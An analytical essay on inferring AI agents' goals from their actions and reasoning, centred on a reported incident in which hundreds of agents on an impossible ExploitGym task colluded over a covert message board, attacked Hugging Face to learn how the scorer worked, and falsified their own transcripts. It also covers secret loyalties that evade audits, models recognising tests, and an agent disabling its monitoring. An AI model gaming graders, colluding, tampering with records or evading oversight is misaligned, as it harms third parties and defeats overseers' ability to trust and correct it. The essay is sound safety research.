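Suppose a coding agent deletes failing tests in 4% of runs. Measurements at earlier checkpoints could show that the rate was 1% until the developer began reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and then rose. That stage of training would then be a likely cause, and a control run without those tasks could confirm it. If the rate also rises with the number of tasks that have faulty tests, the developer has good reason to suspect those tasks. If the agent learned to program well before it began deleting tests,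 the developer may be able to stop training earlier or repair the tasks without the agent losing much skill.

A rise in how often an agent deletes tests over training does not show what the agent is trying to achieve. The same training could have produced an agent whose goal is to make tests pass, one whose goal is to get a high score from whatever grades it, or one with a narrow habit of deleting files that cause errors. All three would delete more tests as training continued, so measuring the rate more precisely would not distinguish between them.

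If other kinds of cheating increase along with the deletions, a narrow habit becomes a less likely explanation. To tell whether the model's goal is to pass the tests or to please the grader, we would need a task in which the two require different actions.

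## Inferring motives from agents' actions and written reasoning

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on tasks for which they had found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that the grader would reject those answers. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to work out why they did so from their messages, actions and written reasoning.

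### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program by using one specified weakness. The agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data it could not otherwise see. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness does not give access to the flag, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but the agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

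Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated HPIM after the incident, so the investigators could read what it had written but could not give it new prompts.

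### Why the scorer seemed to matter more than the answers

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The best evidence for this is that the agents already had answers, since METR reports that within four hours they had a general way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not actually running that check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks.

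The agents kept working for days after finding the answers. This would be hard to explain from their actions alone if we assumed they understood the scoring. Their written reasoning showed what they believed about the scoring, which explained why they continued.

The order of events also fits METR's conclusion. By July 10, most messages on the board were about three projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring. The attack grew out of this work. Hugging Face hosts datasets of agents' past runs, and the agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer worked. On the morning of July 11, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others switched to the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than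 90% joined.

METR had to reconstruct the times of actions, using evidence such as an agent checking the date. To test the method, it hid known times and estimated them from the known times around them. Of about 139,000 estimates, 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. This is accurate enough to establish the order of events that were hours or days apart.

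One agent coordinated much of the work and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a few of its early assignments, it asked other agents to look for a legitimate way to complete its task, but most were about making cheating look legitimate to the scorer. It later told some agents to look for any connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym programs. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. This would be expected if the attack was only a means to an end, but the coordinator's transcript stops soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

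The decline of the attack as a whole is even weaker evidence. Activity fell sharply on July 12, which METR attributes partly to the lack of useful findings about the scorer. But activity would have fallen anyway, because a large share of the agents, including all eleven main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running by early that day. Most of them stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control had ended their runs.

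METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each reason they gave. An agent could have several.

| Reason given for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
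| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts barely separate the two main explanations, because at least 86 agents must have given both of the top two reasons. When GPT-5.6 Sol picked one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. METR considers the two hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other runs to learn about the scorer. METR also had no time to check the labels in detail. The agents already had the flags, which is therefore better evidence for the conclusion than the table is.

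### Rival explanations

The agents may have joined because training had taught them to cooperate. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose. Many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some risked ruining their own runs so that others could learn from the result, and one agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath".

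Several of these volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had already seen their flags in a way that they expected the scorer to detect, and one reasoned that its "own utility maybe already near zero". By contrast, an agent that still hoped to pass had prepared a trick that might have revealed more about the scorer, but removed it minutes before submitting its work. It reasoned that the risk to its own task was more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, while the trick would help only if its existing flag was wrong, which it considered less than 5% likely. This agent, at least, was not putting the group first regardless of the risk to its own task.

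The agents may also have been following instructions. OpenAI gave them their original instructions, but they may have treated requests on the board as further instructions. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received assignments from the main coordinator, directly or through others. Some agents also deferred to the board on questions of conduct. One asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset, then dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

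Neither rival explanation rules out METR's. Trained cooperation or obedience could explain why an individual agent took up the board's projects, while the problem of the scorer explains why the board had those projects. METR's conclusion is therefore safer as a claim about the purpose of the joint effort than about the goal of each agent. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The first agent to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that even if everything else failed, the records there might contain something new.

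METR's scans of 10 to 30 transcripts found that agents often recognised that the attack was not allowed, which is evidence against the more innocent explanation that they thought it was. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent refused to take part. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

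### Problems with the evidence

METR's first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a selection can show how attackers reasoned, but not how common attacks were, because it leaves out agents that did nothing suspicious. OpenAI later estimated that these transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the address of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and traced 93 of them to the exact action that wrote each one. It believes six of the other seven also came from agents in the collection.

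The collection was nearly complete for agents that used the board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The transcripts cannot show how the 1,200 agents that joined the board differed from the rest, or how agents with the same impossible task behaved if they never found it.

Some of METR's figures depend heavily on definitions. A scan found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. In a collection of 1,300 transcripts, these percentages correspond to about 260 and 650 agents.

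In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but the scan missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Investigators normally check an agent's stated reasons against its recorded actions, which is less reliable if the agent can alter the record. METR looked for signs that agents had manipulated their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none.

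Readers outside OpenAI can check little of this. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30. METR paraphrased others and marked places where it was unsure what the agent had meant.

### AI analysts

The investigators could not have read so much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing and producing well over a thousand pages. The investigators tried to check the results, but the underlying passages were hard to understand without a lot of context.

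Some of the errors they caught were serious. An analyst agent left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier could not reliably distinguish attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so METR merged the two categories. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

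GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

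This bias affects some of METR's conclusions more than others. METR reports that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about deceiving people. An analyst that makes excuses for agents would miss the cases that would contradict the finding about deceiving people. The conclusion that agents wanted to cheat the scorer is less affected, because that motive is unflattering and the board's messages also support the conclusion.

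GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model lied in its analysis, though METR noticed no lies. Critics argued that the method would fail if the models really were colluding, which is the case that matters most. Having another developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts would have been a partial safeguard, because unrelated models are less likely to share loyalties or blind spots.

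Critics also objected to the terms of the investigation. OpenAI limited it to the period up to July 13, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. The agreed questions did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or what the agents would have done in other circumstances. This severely limits what the investigation can show about the agents' goals, because a goal is supposed to predict behaviour in new situations.

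Other critics said that the investigation was not truly independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR back. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where the report notes it.

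### Tracing labels back to their sources

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that makes an AI analyst's labels easier to check. The software numbers the main agent's outputs to form a timeline and places all other information along it. Some of this information comes directly from the record, such as when a person sent the agent a message. LLM judges supply the rest, for example by labelling each output with the kind of work the agent was doing. A reader can follow any label back to the passage it describes, and the software keeps the judge's prompt and answer.

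Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent wrote a machine-learning paper, starting sub-agents 79 times to help. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five verdicts agreed for 474 of the outputs (81.7%). Transect measures disagreement as the share of the ten pairs of verdicts that differ, so a four-to-one split scores 40% and a three-to-two split 60%.

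A model may well misread a passage the same way five times, so agreement across runs does not mean that a label is correct. Running GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly would not have removed its tendency to read the agents in METR's transcripts sympathetically.

The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, but the judge may also have overlooked some in outputs that were mainly about something else, because each output could have only one label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that a behaviour was absent.

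Pilditch and colleagues are similarly careful about motives. Reviewing and writing up the paper used roughly three-quarters of the tokens spent on new work, while thinking of solutions used very few. The agent might prefer writing to science, its tools might have supported scientific work poorly, or it might have done scientific thinking that the transcript did not record. Transect cannot distinguish between these explanations. Pilditch and colleagues suggest changing the tools or the instructions to see whether the pattern changes.

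They also tried to label why agents opened files that other agents had written. Of 922 such events, the purpose of 558 remained unclear. The clearest cases had a documented reason. For example, one sub-agent opened a review of the paper after being told to fix nine problems with the paper's presentation, and all five verdicts were that it was responding to an assessment. Even then, the record of it opening the file did not show that it used what it read.

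Links like Transect's would make METR's table of motives easier to check. Someone could pick 20 of the 97 agents labelled as interested in the scorer and read the passages behind the labels. If all 20 labels were right, the Wilson interval for the share of correct labels would run from 84% to 100%. If several were wrong, the investigators could correct the count for the judge's error rate.

### When written reasoning is evidence of motive

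Correct labels show only what the agents wrote about their motives. Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the behaviour. Researchers usually test this by planting hints, as Young did, and models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning models' answers to ordinary prompts and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. They also warn that results with hints may not carry over to other settings, citing a training method by Hase and Potts (2026) that improved faithfulness by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

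In a hint experiment, the model can usually answer without writing anything about the hint. But an agent that spends days on a complicated plan has to write down much of it, because later steps depend on what is in its context. The agents used their notes about the scorer to carry out the work, so the notes are better evidence than an explanation added to an answer the model could have given anyway.

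Reasoning is also more convincing if it matches what the agent does next. The agent that judged its trick too risky then removed it, and the one that received a veto wrote that it should not send the email. It also helps if the reasoning includes things an agent seeking approval would leave out. The agents wrote openly about faking evidence, although a scorer with access to their full transcripts could have read it. METR suggests that they were unconcerned partly because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning. If a developer penalised models for incriminating thoughts, they might make the same plans without writing them down.

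The agents' reasoning is weaker evidence of why they chose to help one another. One agent hesitated for some time over a request to sacrifice its run. After another agent pressed it to keep its promise, it wrote that fairness and the benefit to others justified going ahead. Its reasoning would look much the same whether it acted for those reasons or training had made it likely to give in to pressure and then write a justification.

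An agent's written reasoning can also leave its beliefs unclear. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent running on the model Mythos 5 tried a *supply-chain attack*, which targets software that other people's systems depend on. It created an account on the software-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over someone who maintained such software. According to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought everything was part of the test, its motive was very different from that of an agent knowingly deceiving a stranger.

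### Changing the suspected cause

If an investigator can still query the model, the most direct way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with a system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real chatbot conversations.
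2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code could return values from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving 2 to 9. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range the code did not use. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error.

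Karvonen and colleagues count a proposed cause as confirmed if the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as rejected if the change is 15 points or less. With 30 answers to each version and a rate near 50%, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 13 points. Chance alone would therefore rarely produce a change of 50 points, but a real effect of 10 or 15 points could easily go unnoticed. A typical investigation costs one or two dollars.

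The researchers trust the measured changes more than the investigator's explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. One edit can alter several things at once, and some behaviours change with almost any rewording. They used LLM judges to remove such cases from their evaluation data.

Asking a model why it did something may not be a reliable substitute for experiments. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved a great deal. But when the researchers trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. They found no sign that a model had special access to its own reasons. Models trained to explain their behaviour in their own words sometimes gave confident, specific explanations that were wrong, and these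 misled stronger models that relied on them.

Finding a cause is also not the same as finding a goal. The names "max" and "min" caused Gemma's error, but the error served no purpose. Evidence of a goal comes from several edits that change the behaviour in the way the goal predicts. For the Hugging Face attack, an investigator could copy a transcript up to the point where an agent is about to join, change one fact, and let the agent continue many times in a simulated environment. The three explanations predict different results:

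| Change to the agent's situation | Agent wants to get its own cheating past the scorer | Agent follows other agents' instructions | Agent helps other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that the scorer checks only its own flag | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The board contains the same information but no assignments | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| The other agents no longer need help, but its own task is unsolved | Continues | Continues if told to | Stops |

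Real results would probably be less clear, because an agent may have several motives and may notice that the situation is artificial. The simulation would also have to be convincing without exposing anyone to a real attack. Evaluators have begun to build such simulations. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

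METR could not run these experiments on HPIM. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents, and the two models may have had different motives. Editing prompts also would not show whether training had taught the agents to cooperate. OpenAI would have to test that by training a comparable model without the cooperative tasks and putting it in the same situation.

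## What it means when a corpus shows no sign of a goal

An investigator may search a corpus and find no sign of a harmful goal. The strength of this evidence depends on how many outputs the corpus contains, which prompts produced them, and whether the search would have detected behaviour caused by such a goal.

### The rule of three

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent samples all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

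$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers commonly use this *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. Thirty clean samples give an upper bound of 10%. A clean corpus of 8,600 sessions, about as many as Transluce's researchers examined, would give a bound of 0.035%, or about one session in 2,900.

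*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no adverse effects does not show that a drug is safe, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same applies to an LLM judge. If the judge catches only half of the real cases, the bound for 8,600 sessions doubles to 0.07%, and if it cannot recognise the behaviour, there is no bound. The bound also assumes that the sessions are independent. If they came from 200 developers, and each developer's projects either always or never gave the agent a reason to misbehave, the effective sample size would be 200 and the bound 1.5%.

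The bound also applies only to the mix of prompts in the corpus. Suppose a test contradicts the instructions in 2% of the 8,600 sessions. An agent that never deleted a test then had only 172 opportunities to delete one that contradicted its instructions, so the upper bound on its rate of deleting such tests is 1.7%, about fifty times the bound for the whole corpus. With ten such sessions, the bound would be 26%. With none, an agent that always deletes such tests would produce the same clean corpus as one that never does. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule separately to subgroups of patients, such as age groups. Investigators can do the same with types of prompt, if they can guess which types matter. Kempf and colleagues' ordinary chat prompts, for instance, gave a model almost no occasion to reveal that it assumed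 its user was female.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses would take about three million samples that don't show it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use far fewer by learning more from each prompt. They measure a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the behaviour, which can be above zero even if every answer so far has been harmless.

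They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. If one prompt in *n* has an elicitation probability of at least *Q(n)*, then for large *n*

$$-\log Q(n) \approx k\,n^{-c}$$

where *k* and *c* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set. Suppose the worst of 10 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour, the worst of 100 has a one-in-a-million chance, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The powers of ten are 9, 6 and 4, each a third smaller than the last. Continuing the pattern gives about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. Someone who collected one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

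Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of their experiments relied on token probabilities, since estimating such small chances by repeated sampling takes many samples. They also assumed that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same distribution. The method could easily miss a goal with a narrow trigger, because the forecasting curve would be fitted to prompts unrelated to that trigger.

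One harmless answer proves little about how a model will respond to other prompts, or even to the same prompt again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

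To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, draw *k* answers from this altered version, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here *h* is 1 if answer *y*<sub>i</sub> is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely therefore counts as a thousandth of a case. This method can estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires white-box access. The estimates also apply only to the exact wording of a request, since an innocent rephrasing could change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

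*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces a black-box alternative called RareTrap. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, explores similar prompts and repeats. It then estimates the probability of a behaviour by multiplying the shares of prompts that pass each stage. If 10% pass each of the first three stages and 20% pass the last, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to study excessively long and repetitive responses, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. The method suits length because prompts that produce fairly long responses help locate those that produce very long ones. A hidden goal may give no such partial signs. The estimate also depends on how RareTrap generates its prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution that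 it does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Real conversations are a better starting point for that purpose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an older model and has a new model write the next response. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour through three releases. Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), though the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

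Williams and colleagues decided in advance that if they found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 responses from real use, they would conclude that none occurred at a rate of 0.00286% or more. This bound is looser than the 0.0004% given by the rule of three because they assumed that their audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kinds. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be just under 10%.

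### A secret loyalty that audits missed

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested what auditors can find when a model's bad behaviour has a narrow trigger. Their model organisms, Qwen models of three sizes, encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views in that politician's favour. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of triggering conversations, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

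The auditors used five techniques with fixed prompts, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer for it. They ran each technique's ten prompts three times, giving 30 samples for every combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any model and technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
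| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of situation that triggers this loyalty | 0% |
| Which politician the model favours, but not the trigger | 17% |

At the first three levels of knowledge, each model gave 450 answers without revealing its loyalty. If those answers were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of revealing answers to such prompts at 0.7%. Yet the same model showed the behaviour in about 70% of triggering conversations. Both figures can be correct because they describe different prompts.

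The 17% is 5 answers out of 30, with a Wilson interval from 7% to 34%, so the study cannot show which technique works best. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations and adapts during them, also failed to distinguish the loyal models reliably from ordinary ones until it was given both the politician and the trigger. It then drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before it had been trained to be loyal, so a disturbing answer was not enough to establish a loyalty.

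Comparing politicians was more useful. When the auditors knew the trigger and used fixed prompts naming the favoured politician, they detected the behaviour 18% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% when the prompts named four other politicians. An auditor with no suspect could in principle test every politician this way. But 100 politicians and 50 possible triggers make 5,000 combinations, which would require 100,000 conversations at 20 each. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad list.

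Screening the training data worked better, though outside auditors seldom have access to it. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations in three proportions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random examples from each mixture for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the mixture was harmful, seven examples received the top rating and five of them were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, three received the top rating and one was harmful. A sample of 100 from the first mixture would contain about 12 harmful examples, so the screen missed many of them, but a developer needs to find only one to start an investigation.

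These results are more about a hidden tendency than a full goal. Lamerton and Roger tested whether the models would encourage certain users, but not whether the models would find new ways to help the politician. A model with a broader loyalty might do more harm, but its outputs could also reveal that loyalty on more occasions.

### Detecting a change without its purpose

The altered models behaved almost exactly like the originals in ordinary chat. Lamerton and Roger measured the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average evidence each token gives about which of two models wrote it. This evidence is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and its unit is the *nat*. For the middle-sized model, the divergence was 0.0043 nats per token.

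Suppose an investigator suspects that a company has replaced a model with the altered version, and has both models' token probabilities for the service's outputs. A thousand tokens would provide about 4.3 nats of evidence on average, which favours the right model by *e*<sup>4.3</sup>, or about 74 to 1. This figure is for text from the original model, but the figure for text from the altered model should be similar because the difference between the models is so small. The investigator could therefore detect the change from a few pages of harmless conversation, even if no reader could see a difference.

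The investigator would still not know the purpose of the change, because fine-tuning a model to write better recipes could produce the same divergence. The size of the divergence doesn't help either. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained on diluted harmful data diverged about five times as much, at 0.021 to 0.024 nats per token, but showed the loyalty slightly less often, in 56% to 65% of triggering conversations.

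### Models that recognise tests

An elicited corpus may also show no sign of a goal because the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from several traditional tests and from real use, then asked fresh copies of GPT-5.2 which transcripts came from tests. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. They mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Simulated conversations, which begin with a real user's messages, looked much more like real use.

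In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a more varied set of 746 transcripts. The models distinguished tests from real use with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Writing style can account for part of such a score, since every model in one comparison judged Claude's transcripts more typical of real use than those of Claude's rivals. Li and colleagues developed a correction for this.

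These experiments ask models to identify tests, so they don't show whether models do so unprompted while working. Many developers therefore look for remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning, but this can be badly misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI results on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only these remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses this kind of count, also notes that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

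To detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so, Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model added the sign 99.7% of the time, but it commented on the test-like question in its reasoning in only 17% of a sample. A model that easily recognizes one test may not recognize another. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the Qwen model added the sign only 5% of the time, though this rose to 94.3% when the instructions described the conversation as an evaluation.

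A model's recognition of a test matters here only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Another 2025 study found that strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of tests changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. A 2026 study of open-weight models found small effects at most. Recognition could also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation if it believes nothing there has real consequences.

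If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, far fewer samples are useful. Suppose it recognises 990 of 1,000 tests and would never misbehave in those. Only the other ten provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If no misbehaviour appears, the 95% upper bound on its misbehaviour rate in such cases is therefore 26% instead of 0.3%.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

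Even in an unguarded moment, a model's outputs may carry traces of a trait that no reader could find. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through text that appears to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment in four steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
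2. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it named the wolf in up to 50.4% of its answers when using its default *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The figure reached 97.9% when the system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT during both fine-tuning and testing.

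Clustering, feature labels and LLM judges depend on what a text says or how it is written, so they would probably not detect the preference for wolves in those 10,000 lists. The lists still differ statistically from those of an ordinary model. According to research that Nief and colleagues cite, the effect depends on the few tokens where the teacher and student would make different predictions, and disappears if the student isn't trained on them. An investigator with both models' token probabilities might notice the difference, but would learn only that the teacher favoured certain numbers. They would learn far more by asking the teacher about its favourite animal.

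The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. The transfer was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on keeping the same system prompt. The student that had named the wolf in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt it had seen in training. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

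Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Their evidence supports this well for the open-weight models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues had found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Subliminal learning therefore seems unlikely to explain most clean corpora. It is a more serious problem for screening training data, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a sophisticated attacker might use related methods to get harmful data past a screen.

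### Does a goal that never shows itself matter?

A developer might reply that a goal absent from all real use does little harm, even if the model would pursue it in a contrived situation. This is reasonable if the corpus covers nearly all use and future use resembles past use. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10% have answered. If the residents are truthful, burglary must be rare in the first city. OpenAI's forecasts also suggest that conversations with one model can predict fairly well how people will use the next.

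Few corpora are so complete. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file. A separate experiment in the same study covered coding agents, but only as used by OpenAI's employees. A sample can also miss behaviour that does a lot of harm if the service is large enough. After 8,600 clean sessions, a behaviour could still occur in 0.035% of sessions, or about 3,500 a day for a service with 10 million daily sessions. That rate may be tolerable for badly formatted tables, but not for attacks on people's computers.

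The reply also fails if someone is looking for the trigger. Ordinary users might never set off a secret loyalty, but whoever planted it knows how. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, can make a rare failure much more common.

The most important exception is when a clean record leads people to change how they use the model. Suppose a coding agent would switch off its own monitoring if it had an administrator's password. After six months of clean transcripts, its developer decides it is trustworthy and gives it one. The transcripts were accurate, but they contained no evidence about what the agent would do with the password, because it had never had one. Williams and colleagues likewise warn that old conversations may not reveal risks from a model's new abilities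 or tools.

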